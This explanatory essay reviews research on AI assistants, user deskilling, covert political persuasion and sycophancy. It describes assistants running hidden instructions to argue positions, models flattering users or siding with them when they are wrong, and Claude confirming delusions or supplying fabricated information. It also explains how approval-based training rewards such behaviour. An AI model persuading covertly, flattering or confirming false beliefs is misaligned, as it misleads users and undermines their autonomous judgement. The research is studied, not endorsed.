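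A later trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors the figure rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had performed each procedure. Some of the doctors who found fewer polyps in the last period had done only a handful of colonoscopies in it.

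Small changes are hard to rule out with so few doctors. For the experienced group, the margin of error runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. That range includes a modest loss of skill, but not one as large as the 31% fall that Budzyń and colleagues estimated in the odds of finding an adenoma. The two studies measured different growths, and neither randomly assigned which doctors used AI.

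Another difference is that the Polish doctors still had the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The Polish doctors may have searched less carefully out of habit when it was off. If that explains the different results, their decline was complacency rather than a lost skill, and it might disappear once people know they are on their own. Ruth's routine is more like the Polish doctors', because she switches between her assistant and sources she has to judge herself.

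### What a survey of heavy users can show

Surveys cover much longer periods of use. In the survey of 666 people by Gerlich (2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite, heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower. This is a correlation, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* gives it as an example of why the field needed randomised experiments.

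The cause could run in the opposite direction, because people who dislike effortful thought have more reason to hand it to an AI. Suppose people who enjoy thinking score 70 on a critical thinking test and use AI once a week, while people who dislike it score 50 and use AI every day. A survey would find that daily users score 20 points lower, even if AI had never changed anyone's score. A third factor, such as an exhausting job, could also produce the pattern if it led people to use AI more and left them less energy for careful thought.

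Measuring the same people repeatedly could show whether heavy use came before a decline in critical thinking. If it did, reverse causation would be less likely, although something else might still have caused both. The correlation is compatible with the carry-over effect but adds little evidence for it, especially as Lau and colleagues found that frequent users reported checking AI output slightly more.

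### Why a corrected belief is not a skill

Conversations with an AI can leave people with more accurate beliefs long after the conversations end. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot responded to their reasons. Rani and colleagues describe the result as a large and durable reduction in belief of about 22%. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade without presenting evidence against the theory, so people seem to have retained something from the evidence.

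This is consistent with the studies in which nothing lasted, because they tested different things. Costello and his colleagues retested the belief the chatbot had argued against. Rani's and Jaidka's teams tested whether people could judge claims that no one had discussed with them. If the assistant convinces Ruth that a picture of a flooded street comes from another city, she may remember that for years. To catch the next misleading picture, she has to suspect it, think of looking for the original, and know how to find it. The assistant did all three for her the first time, so she may not have learned to do any of them herself.

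Facts can still help people judge new claims on the same subject. Someone who has learned why one story about a rigged election was false may recognise the same mistake in another, depending on how much the stories have in common. General suspicion is a poor substitute for knowing the facts, because it makes people reject true claims as well as false ones.

Lasting corrections are evidence against the simplest version of the carry-over effect, in which relying on AI always leaves people worse informed. But an accurate assistant may improve a person's beliefs without improving their judgement. A misleading one could also leave people with lasting false beliefs, since part of the change in political opinions that Hackenburg and colleagues measured remained a month later.

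### From fake pictures to human persuaders

No study described here measures how much a human persuader can sway someone who has come to rely on an assistant. The studies measure unaided detection, persistence and diagnosis, which are proxies for that, some of them remote. A doctor looking for polyps or a person solving a fraction problem doesn't face someone who is trying to mislead them. The man posing as Ruth's bank would have an answer to her doubts and a reason why she must act immediately.

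Judging fake news comes closest to resisting a persuader, since a fake picture can also deceive people. But participants knew that some items were fake and that they had to find them. Ruth gets no such warning when she answers the phone, and her difficulty may lie in becoming suspicious at all. Someone who had lost the habit of questioning claims could do well on a test where she was told to question them, and still believe the caller.

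A loss of skill might also affect persuasion less than it appears to. If Ruth notices that her judgement has got worse, she may be more careful with strangers, or refuse to decide anything until she has asked her assistant. Researchers could test this by extending a trial like Jaidka's so that, some time after participants stop using the AI, a stranger tries to talk them into several true and false claims.

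## How much does a familiar assistant persuade people in everyday use?

In most persuasion experiments, the researchers choose the topic and pay people to discuss it. Ruth picks her own topics, so anyone using her assistant to influence her would have to wait for the relevant subject to come up. But she knows the assistant well, and a passing remark from it might convince her more than the same remark from a stranger. Velez and colleagues designed their experiment on covert persuasion to reproduce both the user's choice of topics and her familiarity with the assistant.

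### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up for an assistant the team had built to resemble ChatGPT or Claude. It could search the web, hold spoken conversations and write code, and ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People who already used another assistant could import a summary of their preferences from it. For about four weeks, participants earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim.

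The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income. Another 1,106 had the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also had the ordinary assistant, but during the final survey they talked with a separate chatbot that openly argued against their view. Everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

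Under the hidden instruction, when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, the assistant was to explain basic income in passing and add a sentence or two for or against it. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening arose. The researchers expected basic income to be an easy subject for persuasion because few Americans have settled views on it and it relates to many everyday questions about work and money.

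Covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 SD towards the side the assistant argued for, with a margin of error from zero to 0.069. That result was statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect, and the estimates didn't grow over time. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

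### Correcting for people who never saw the argument

After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks. Even with these changes, the assistant brought up basic income in only 3.4% of the group's conversations.

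The 0.034 SD figure therefore averages people who received the argument with people who didn't. Some mentions also failed to argue the intended side. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instruction had no effect on anyone who never received the argument, the effect *e* on those who did follows from:

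0.034 = 0.51 × *e* + 0.49 × 0, so *e* = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The researchers' own figure, from unrounded numbers, is 0.068 SD, with a margin of error from zero to 0.136. Reaching everyone would have roughly doubled the effect, to only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Rare exposure therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold difference, leaving a factor of about five unexplained.

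### Why the remarks did so little

The remarks were short. In a typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues linked persuasion to the number of factual claims a model makes, and a short remark has room for very few. The covert remarks against basic income were also tentative, often acknowledging its benefits before expressing doubt.

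A pilot during the getting-acquainted period suggests that brevity mattered more than concealment. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the same assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. Its aim was still hidden, but this time the whole conversation was about the subject. Attitudes differed by 0.17 SD between the two groups. The table compares this with the results for basic income.

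| | Shift towards the side argued |
|---|---|
| **Eight weeks of covert remarks, whole group** | 0.034 SD |
| **The same, corrected for exposure** | 0.068 SD |
| **The same, for people with an opening in the last 24 hours** | 0.14 SD |
| **Paid discussion of social media, hidden aim** | 0.17 SD |
| **One open conversation about basic income** | 0.36 SD |

The third row suggests that the effect of a remark fades quickly. It covers the quarter of participants who, within a day of the final survey, had a conversation in which basic income could naturally have come up. Widening the window to a week reduced the corrected effect from 0.14 to 0.087 SD. The participants in the one-day group weren't randomly selected, so they may have differed from the others in ways besides timing. The social media effect also faded, to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD after nine, which was too small to distinguish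 from zero.

Fading also makes the tenfold comparison somewhat unfair. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the time of the survey. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation faded at the same rate, it would have been about 0.14 SD after a month, only twice the corrected effect of the covert remarks. The researchers could have checked this with a second survey they had planned for four weeks later, but they cancelled it because the covert effect in the first survey was so small.

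More remarks didn't produce a larger effect either. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to make one. The third with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded. This rules out a strong effect of repetition but not a weak one. People who received the argument moved by about 0.07 SD after two or three such conversations, so one more might have added 0.02 or 0.03 SD, which the comparison was too imprecise to detect.

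### What users noticed

Compared with the control group, people in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased (by 0.12 SD) and as trying slightly harder to persuade them (by 0.13 SD). For the openly persuasive chatbot, the differences were 1.28 and 1.55 SD. So open persuasion was more than ten times as noticeable as covert persuasion and about ten times as effective. By that rough measure, hiding the persuasion didn't produce more influence for a given amount of suspicion. Participants had learned from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

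Their suspicions had little effect on their behaviour. The covert group said they were slightly less willing to keep using the assistant or recommend it, by 0.11 SD on each question. But they trusted it as much as the other participants did and sent about as many messages. Jones and colleagues found that people who received no feedback kept following a bad adviser. Something similar may have happened here, because nothing showed participants which of the assistant's remarks about basic income were one-sided.

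### Did familiarity help the persuader?

Everyone in the main experiment spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, so the experiment can't show whether familiarity made them easier to persuade. Testing that would have required randomly giving some people a month with the assistant and others none, then having the same assistant argue with both groups. The experiment does show that a month of familiarity isn't enough to make brief covert remarks very persuasive.

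Before the eight weeks began, average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, more than trust in AI generally did. This fits the first step of the trust effect, in which people come to trust an assistant by using it. However, each week's average included only people who answered that week, so it may have risen partly because people who disliked the assistant had stopped responding. The rise also doesn't show that people trusted the assistant too much, because up to then it had been an ordinary assistant for most purposes.

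The second step, from trust to persuasion, has weaker support. Covert argument moved people who trusted the assistant beforehand by 0.060 SD and the others by 0.021 SD. This difference is in the direction expected from the trust effect, but it could easily have arisen by chance. The effect was also larger among people who were the heaviest users of the platform before the eight weeks began. But the researchers compared 17 subgroups, and most could not be statistically distinguished from each other. When people were grouped by their use of AI before the study, moderate users showed a larger effect, whereas a simple explanation based on habit would predict the largest effect among the most frequent users.

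Another comparison seems to suggest that familiarity reduces persuasion. Before the launch, the team recruited 1,000 people from Prolific, a paid-survey website, to discuss either basic income or an unrelated topic with one of the two models. None of them had used the assistant's platform. A single conversation about basic income moved their views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, well above the 0.36 SD for the voters who had used the assistant for months.

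The samples differ in too many ways for this to be a test of familiarity:

- Regular survey-takers may be more compliant than voters who answered an email.
- Supporters of basic income moved by 0.42 SD in the open conversation and opponents by 0.22 SD, so a sample with a different mix of views would produce a different average.
- The voters had answered a question about basic income almost every week, which could have settled their opinions.
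- The open conversation took place with a chatbot inside the survey, so even the experienced users weren't arguing with the assistant they knew.

### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments overstate how much AI assistants persuade people in everyday use. To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments ensure that participants receive the message, so they measure how persuasive a conversation is once it has begun. In ordinary use, people rarely begin such conversations. A company could make its assistant raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would then be more likely to notice and leave. The researchers scored replies to the same messages with a program that predicts user preferences, and covertly persuasive replies scored 0.41 SD higher than openly persuasive ones. A company's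 hidden instructions must also show up in what the assistant writes, so outside auditors could look for them.

Joshua Kalla co-wrote studies on both sides of this dispute: the field experiment and a survey study from earlier in the year, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). The survey study tested seven models on 19,145 people. In one experiment, talking with a chatbot raised the share of people who would let immigrants in the country illegally pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. The increase was 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Chen and colleagues warned that someone who gained control of an assistant that people rely on for political advice could use it for mass persuasion. The two studies' results can both be right, because a typical participant in the survey study read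 more than 600 words of argument in one sitting, which hardly anyone in the field experiment's covert group would have done.

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that an ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* and finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the technology. This lack of evidence is some reason to doubt predictions of dramatic effects. It is weaker evidence against covert influence by an assistant's provider, because outsiders could easily miss both a hidden instruction and a change in opinion of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

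*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with an AI had sizable effects on behaviour such as signing a real petition. This is evidence against the concern that surveys might exaggerate persuasion by measuring opinions that people never act on. The evidence on donations is mixed. Tadepalli describes an experiment in which AIs persuaded people to give more to charity. But Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found that people donated the same amount whether they had discussed it with an AI, with another person or with nobody. Participants had rated the AI as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, so high ratings for an adviser don't guarantee that people will follow its advice. These results don't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary life.

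The field experiment may also understate what a determined company could do. The instruction limited the assistant to a remark or two, and the researchers didn't train the models to be more persuasive, though Velez and colleagues acknowledge that such training can increase their influence. A company could instead feed the assistant biased sources, so that the answers people asked for were slanted. Participants had also used the assistant for only four weeks, or twelve by the end, whereas some people have used one assistant for years.

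Effects could be smaller or larger on other subjects. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on subjects such as abortion, where people have firm views and seldom consult an assistant. But their argument that chances to persuade are rare applies only when the persuader has to bring up the subject. If someone asks which dishwasher to buy, a sponsor already has that chance, and the question calls for more than a passing remark.

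Small political effects could still matter in a close race. Velez and colleagues estimate that covert argument would move 1% of votes on a basic income proposal, with a margin of error from 1.6 points away from the side being argued for to 3.7 points toward it. If a fifth of voters used the assistant, 1% of their votes would be 0.2% of the total. A shift that small would decide few elections, but attempting it would cost the provider almost nothing.

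### How often people raise politics

Figures from Anthropic give some idea of how often people raise political topics on which an assistant could persuade them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. Politics, public policy or social issues came up in 5.75% of them, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%. On the platform used in the field experiment, where people could choose their topics, 0.74% of conversations were about the midterms.

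These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who ever do something can be higher. Someone who has ten conversations a week will have about 100 in the ten weeks before an election. If one conversation in 10,000 includes a request for a voting recommendation, and nobody asks twice, then one such user in 100 will ask. One request can be enough to influence a vote, especially just before the election, when the effect has little time to fade.

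Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics on Election Day, and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. Most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found the same in other Anthropic data. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures.

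This weakens one of the field experiment's reassurances. Velez and colleagues suggest that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. But engaged voters may still have no opinion about a judge or a bond issue. People most often want an assistant's help deciding on questions like Ruth's about the ballot measure, and she asks hers close to the vote, knowing little about the subject.

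A conversation can also move from information to advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep a Republican out of the top two places in the mayoral primary. She asked Claude for links to progressive groups and for strategic options. Claude linked to voter guides, described the races and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. The advice served an aim she had stated, so it wasn't manipulation. But an assistant with a hidden preference could have given the same kind of answer, and even people who ask only for information depend on which facts the assistant selects.

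### When users lead the assistant

In real conversations, an assistant can mislead people by agreeing with them, as well as by covertly trying to change their minds. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A language model rated whether each conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgements, or act out of line with their own values. The study calls this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

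Severe cases were rare. The most common type, which included Claude confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and under 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of all use.

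The severe rates are approximate because rare events are hard to classify. In tests, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but errors within that margin could still distort the severe rates. If the model mistook one ordinary conversation in 2,000 for a severe case, those mistakes would make up 0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points. It could also miss real cases, and the first screening step discarded roughly one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

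In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted on the AI's advice or sent a message it had written, and showed signs of regret. The true rates are probably higher, because people who change their minds or regret something later may never tell the assistant.

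In most of these conversations, users brought a suspicion or a flattering belief about themselves, asked Claude to confirm it, and built on the confirmation. Claude rarely invented things outright. A person can therefore seek out an assistant's influence and think hard throughout, which fits poorly with the idea that the danger lies mainly in quick, thoughtless acceptance.

The more a conversation suggested that someone depended on Claude to function, the more likely it was to show disempowerment potential, and the more often that potential seemed to have led to harm. But the same model rated dependence, disempowerment potential and harm from the same transcript, so a worrying conversation may have scored highly on all of them for that reason alone. People in a crisis may also become dependent on an assistant and lose their judgement without either causing the other. The study looked at conversations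 one at a time, so it can't show whether anyone became easier to influence through months of use.

The researchers looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People discussed riskier subjects more often, but the share also rose within those subjects. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it happened over months. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, as the trust effect would suggest. Or complaints about basic mistakes may have become rarer as the models made fewer of them, making personal conversations a larger share of those that people rated.

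Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three types of harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which someone appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where people had acted against their own values or taken on judgements that weren't theirs, and people often expressed regret in those conversations. A company can therefore use ratings like these to detect harm that users recognise, but an assistant that misleads people can still get good ratings if they never find out.

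## Which behaviours of an assistant make its users less critical?

An assistant can earn good ratings through its manner as well as its accuracy. It can chat like a friend, remember what users told it last week, praise their questions and take their side. Any of these might make them less critical. The clearest sign would be that they accept more false or unworkable answers, but most experiments measure something easier, such as trust or confidence.

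### A conversational tone

Many people assume that machines can't detect emotions or make subjective judgements. Psychologists call this the negative machine heuristic. This crude rule gives people a reason to hesitate before taking a machine's advice, but a chatbot that talks like a person may make them forget it.

Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested the effect of a conversational style on 477 people who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list, received false information in either a more or a less conversational style, and rated how credible it was. One of the false answers, according to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The more conversational style made the assistant seem less machine-like,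 and people found the false information more credible.

The researchers randomly assigned the tone but not people's ideas about machines, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a chatty tone raises trust than for any explanation of why. Everyone received false information, so the experiment can't show whether a chatty tone makes people worse at telling true from false.

Some participants also had help with checking. One group saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong, another had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence, and a third could choose whether to click it. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked it, but they may already have been suspicious, so the compulsory button is the better test of whether checking changes people's minds.

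### Warmth and personal context

A warm assistant might seem well-meaning to Ruth, and one that explains a pension in terms of running a dental practice might feel familiar. Either could lead her to trust its advice more. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested both behaviours on 407 people in the United Kingdom. The study used an invented city that needed flood barriers, so that nobody would have an opinion beforehand. Participants read experts' recommendation to set money aside for the project's risks, decided whether to approve it, and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and gave their decision and rating again.

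The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. With some people it added praise and emojis, with others it drew analogies from their job, studies or hobbies, and with others it did both or neither. The version that did neither was the most persuasive. Adding only praise and emojis, or only the personal analogies, made the assistant about 7 points less effective at lowering confidence in the experts. Adding both made it about 4 points less effective, a difference that could be due to chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and tailoring may have looked like attempts to persuade. The tailoring was conspicuous, because the assistant announced that it was drawing on the person's background.

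None of this detectably changed people's decisions. With each assistant, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget now rejected it, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it now approved it. The scenario had no right answer, so changing sides wasn't necessarily a mistake. No group reconsidered without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway.

People who used chatbots more often trusted the assistant more, which fits the first step of the trust effect. The second step, from trust to persuasion, was less straightforward. A difference of one SD in frequency of use went with about 0.25 SD more trust in the assistant's competence and 0.25 SD more emotional trust, a feeling of security in relying on it. But trust in competence went with more persuasion and emotional trust with less, by almost equal amounts:

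(0.25 × 0.196) − (0.25 × 0.200) ≈ 0

Frequent users trusted the assistant more, but this extra trust did not predict more persuasion overall. These are correlations, and the researchers measured trust after the conversation, which may have affected it. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly trusted the assistant's competence less, yet they were more likely to follow it. People can evidently be sceptical about AI in general and still accept a particular answer.

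### Memory and personalisation

Personalisation may work differently over several days, as an assistant gathers information about its user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI received summaries of earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a control group.

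On the last day, participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object and could choose from ideas provided by the AI. Some of these ideas were impossible, and participants believed their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible ones. The table separates what participants reported about themselves from what they did.

| | Change over the five days, all groups | Effect of personalisation |
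|---|---|---|
| **Attitude: closeness to the AI** | Rose | None detected |
| **Attitude: the AI's competence and usefulness** | Rose | None detected |
| **Attitude: willingness to take its advice** | Rose | Lower on the first day, but the gap later narrowed |
| **Behaviour: accepting impossible ideas** | Measured once | None detected |
| **Behaviour: accepting plausible ideas** | Measured once | Slightly higher with memory |
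| **Behaviour: sharing personal details** | Rose | Rose faster with memory |

Personalisation didn't make people accept more bad ideas. People whose assistant had memory accepted, on average, about 0.5 more plausible ideas than the control group, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons. If the difference is real, it suggests that memory made people more open to plausible ideas without making them less critical.

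Users were at first less receptive to advice from the personalised assistants, by 0.35 to 0.41 SD. An assistant that seems to know users too soon may put them off. On the first day, the memory group's assistant had nothing to remember, but it had the same instructions about personalising its replies as the questionnaire group's assistant, which may explain why both groups were less receptive.

The changes seen in all three groups are more relevant to habit. Even people whose assistant remembered nothing felt closer to it each day and rated it as more competent. This again fits the first step of the trust effect. But participants chose among the AI's ideas only once, at the end, so the study can't show whether their growing trust made them accept worse ones. After five days, the control and memory groups also said they were less comfortable asking other people for advice. If that lasted, they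 might seek fewer second opinions, which are one of the easiest ways to catch an assistant's mistakes.

People in the memory group revealed more about themselves but did not describe their conversations as more intimate. An advertiser or a fraudster could use these personal details, although such details added little to political persuasion in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Flattery

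Praise from an assistant could make users less defensive, or make disagreeing with it feel ungracious. Jones and colleagues looked for signs of this in the 3,563 conversations from their experiments on advisers with good and bad records. They had GPT-5.5 label each conversation for 14 features, including mathematical arguments, appeals to authority and flattery. Its labels agreed with those of human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other.

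Flattery was the feature most strongly associated with persuasion. When the AI argued against a participant's answer, its odds of success were 1.83 times as high in conversations with flattery, after controlling for other features. For an AI that would otherwise succeed 60% of the time, this corresponds to a success rate of about 73%. Misleading statements were also associated with success, with an odds ratio of 1.58.

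But a model may praise people because they have started to agree with it. To reduce this problem, the researchers also looked at the AI's first message alone, taking account of how the participant had opened the conversation. The association with flattery was stronger there, at 2.49. Still, the researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, so something else about a conversation could have prompted both the praise and the agreement.

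Flattery can't explain most of an AI's influence. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in 8%, but GPT-5 was still highly persuasive.

### Taking the user's side

Agreement may reduce scrutiny more than praise does, because people have little reason to counterargue when an assistant tells them they are right. They may also mistake its agreement for an independent check. Excessive agreement or flattery by an assistant is known as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

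An assistant's agreement is weak evidence if it often agrees with users who are wrong. Suppose Ruth is equally likely to be right or wrong in a quarrel with her sister, and her assistant takes her side 80% of the time when she is right and 51% of the time when she is wrong. By Bayes' rule, its support should raise her confidence only from 50% to 61% (0.80 ÷ 1.31). Support from a friend who takes her side 80% of the time when she is right but 10% of the time when she is wrong should raise it to 89%.

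In one of the team's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. Those who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. In another experiment, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it than when they thought a person had, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

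Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable assistant with a critical one, but included neither a balanced assistant nor a group that had no advice. The critical version may therefore have made people doubt themselves as much as the agreeable one reassured them. The team also varied the tone of the replies, and a friendly, human-like style had no measurable effect on how far people thought they were in the right. A chatty tone raised the credibility of false health information, but praise and emojis made arguments about flood barriers less persuasive. Tone thus seems to have no consistent effect, and it probably matters less than what the assistant says about the user's own position.

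People also rate an assistant as more competent, trustworthy and persuasive when it shares their opinions. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) found this in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They randomly assigned 1,000 people to discuss a topic, such as whether exploring space is worth the money, with an assistant that argued for one side or the other. A persuader might therefore gain someone's trust by agreeing with her about space and then use it to change her mind about taxes, though the experiment didn't test this.

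### Why sycophantic advice can still moderate people

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that talking to a sycophantic AI brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 SD closer together. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting stock prices. They said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to the AI, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. If participants had taken its agreement at face value, its advice would have pushed them further in the direction they were already leaning. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the AI to push people apart.

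Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and adjust for it. Suppose the case for an investment deserves 5 out of 10, but the assistant rates it 7 because the user likes it. A user who expects 2 points of flattery subtracts them and arrives at 5. If the assistant becomes more sycophantic and rates it 9, she still subtracts 2 and arrives at 7. Their results fit this account. When they made the AI more sycophantic than usual, it no longer brought people's views closer together, though it didn't push them apart either.

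People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than less frequent users did, so there was no sign in this setting that regular use made people more gullible. The ordinary AI also improved accuracy by 0.12 SD on tasks with a right answer. These results are reassuring, and the study had a control group without AI, which Cheng's team did not. But people may find it easier to discount encouragement about an investment than support in a quarrel, where they badly want to be in the right.

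### How training on approval could reward these behaviours

Developers can produce a sycophantic assistant without intending to. They commonly train assistants partly on comparisons, in which a person sees two replies and picks the better one. They train a separate program, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each reply a score. Training then makes the assistant more likely to produce replies that score highly. If the people comparing replies like being agreed with, the reward model will give higher scores to replies that agree with the user.

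A small preference can have a large effect. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B depends on the difference *d* between their scores:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*d*))

Suppose that, 55% of the time, raters choose a reply that agrees with them over an equally good one that doesn't. Then *d*, the difference in reward between the two replies, is about 0.2. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight *β*, for moving too far from the model's original behaviour. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(*d*/*β*). If *β* is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, so a model that had agreed half the time would now agree 88% of the time. Real training is messier and also rewards accuracy, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can make an assistant agree much more often.

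Several kinds of evidence support this explanation. Cheng's participants rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% better than critical ones. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave more approval than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), earlier research traces sycophancy at least partly to preference data that reward agreeable answers. Cheng and colleagues argue that training for user satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they did not train any models to test this.

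There is much weaker evidence that commercial pressure is making the problem steadily worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent standard questions to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but sycophancy had not increased since 2024. Their participants also found the extra-sycophantic AI slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with Cheng's results, because people can prefer support to condemnation without wanting unlimited support. Companies may already have settled near the amount of agreement users like best, which could still be more than is good for users' judgement.

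### What developers say their assistants should do

Developers have written rules that conflict with simply maximising approval. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes honesty and human agency among its values. On a natural reading, honesty means not telling Ruth that a weak argument is strong, and human agency means leaving the decision about the ballot measure to her.

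Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, is more specific about influence. It tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is unwilling to disclose that it is trying to influence someone. Strategic flattery fails that test, since an assistant could hardly admit that it had praised Ruth's question to make her accept the answer.

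The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn to write it. The case is different if the person has said she wants to improve her skills. Endorsement on reflection is a stricter standard than approval, because a user can enjoy an answer today and later regret having depended on it. It is also harder to train for, because a thumbs-up only records whether the user liked the answer at the time.

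Such documents state what a company intends and are not evidence of how its assistant behaves. The drop in flattery between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 suggests that this behaviour can change a good deal from one model to the next, but not that a written rule caused the change.

### When a user just wants a quick answer

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant to keep every answer to one line. There are good reasons to do as she asks. If it added 30 seconds of explanation to each of her forty daily answers, she would lose 20 minutes a day, or about 80 hours over 240 working days. She knows what her time is worth, and most of the answers are right. An assistant that decides which of her beliefs need more thought also gains a new kind of influence, because its maker could have it raise doubts about only one side of the ballot measure. And the extra effort might not help her much. In the trial by Jaidka and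 colleagues, the benefit of a chatbot that asked guiding questions disappeared within a week.

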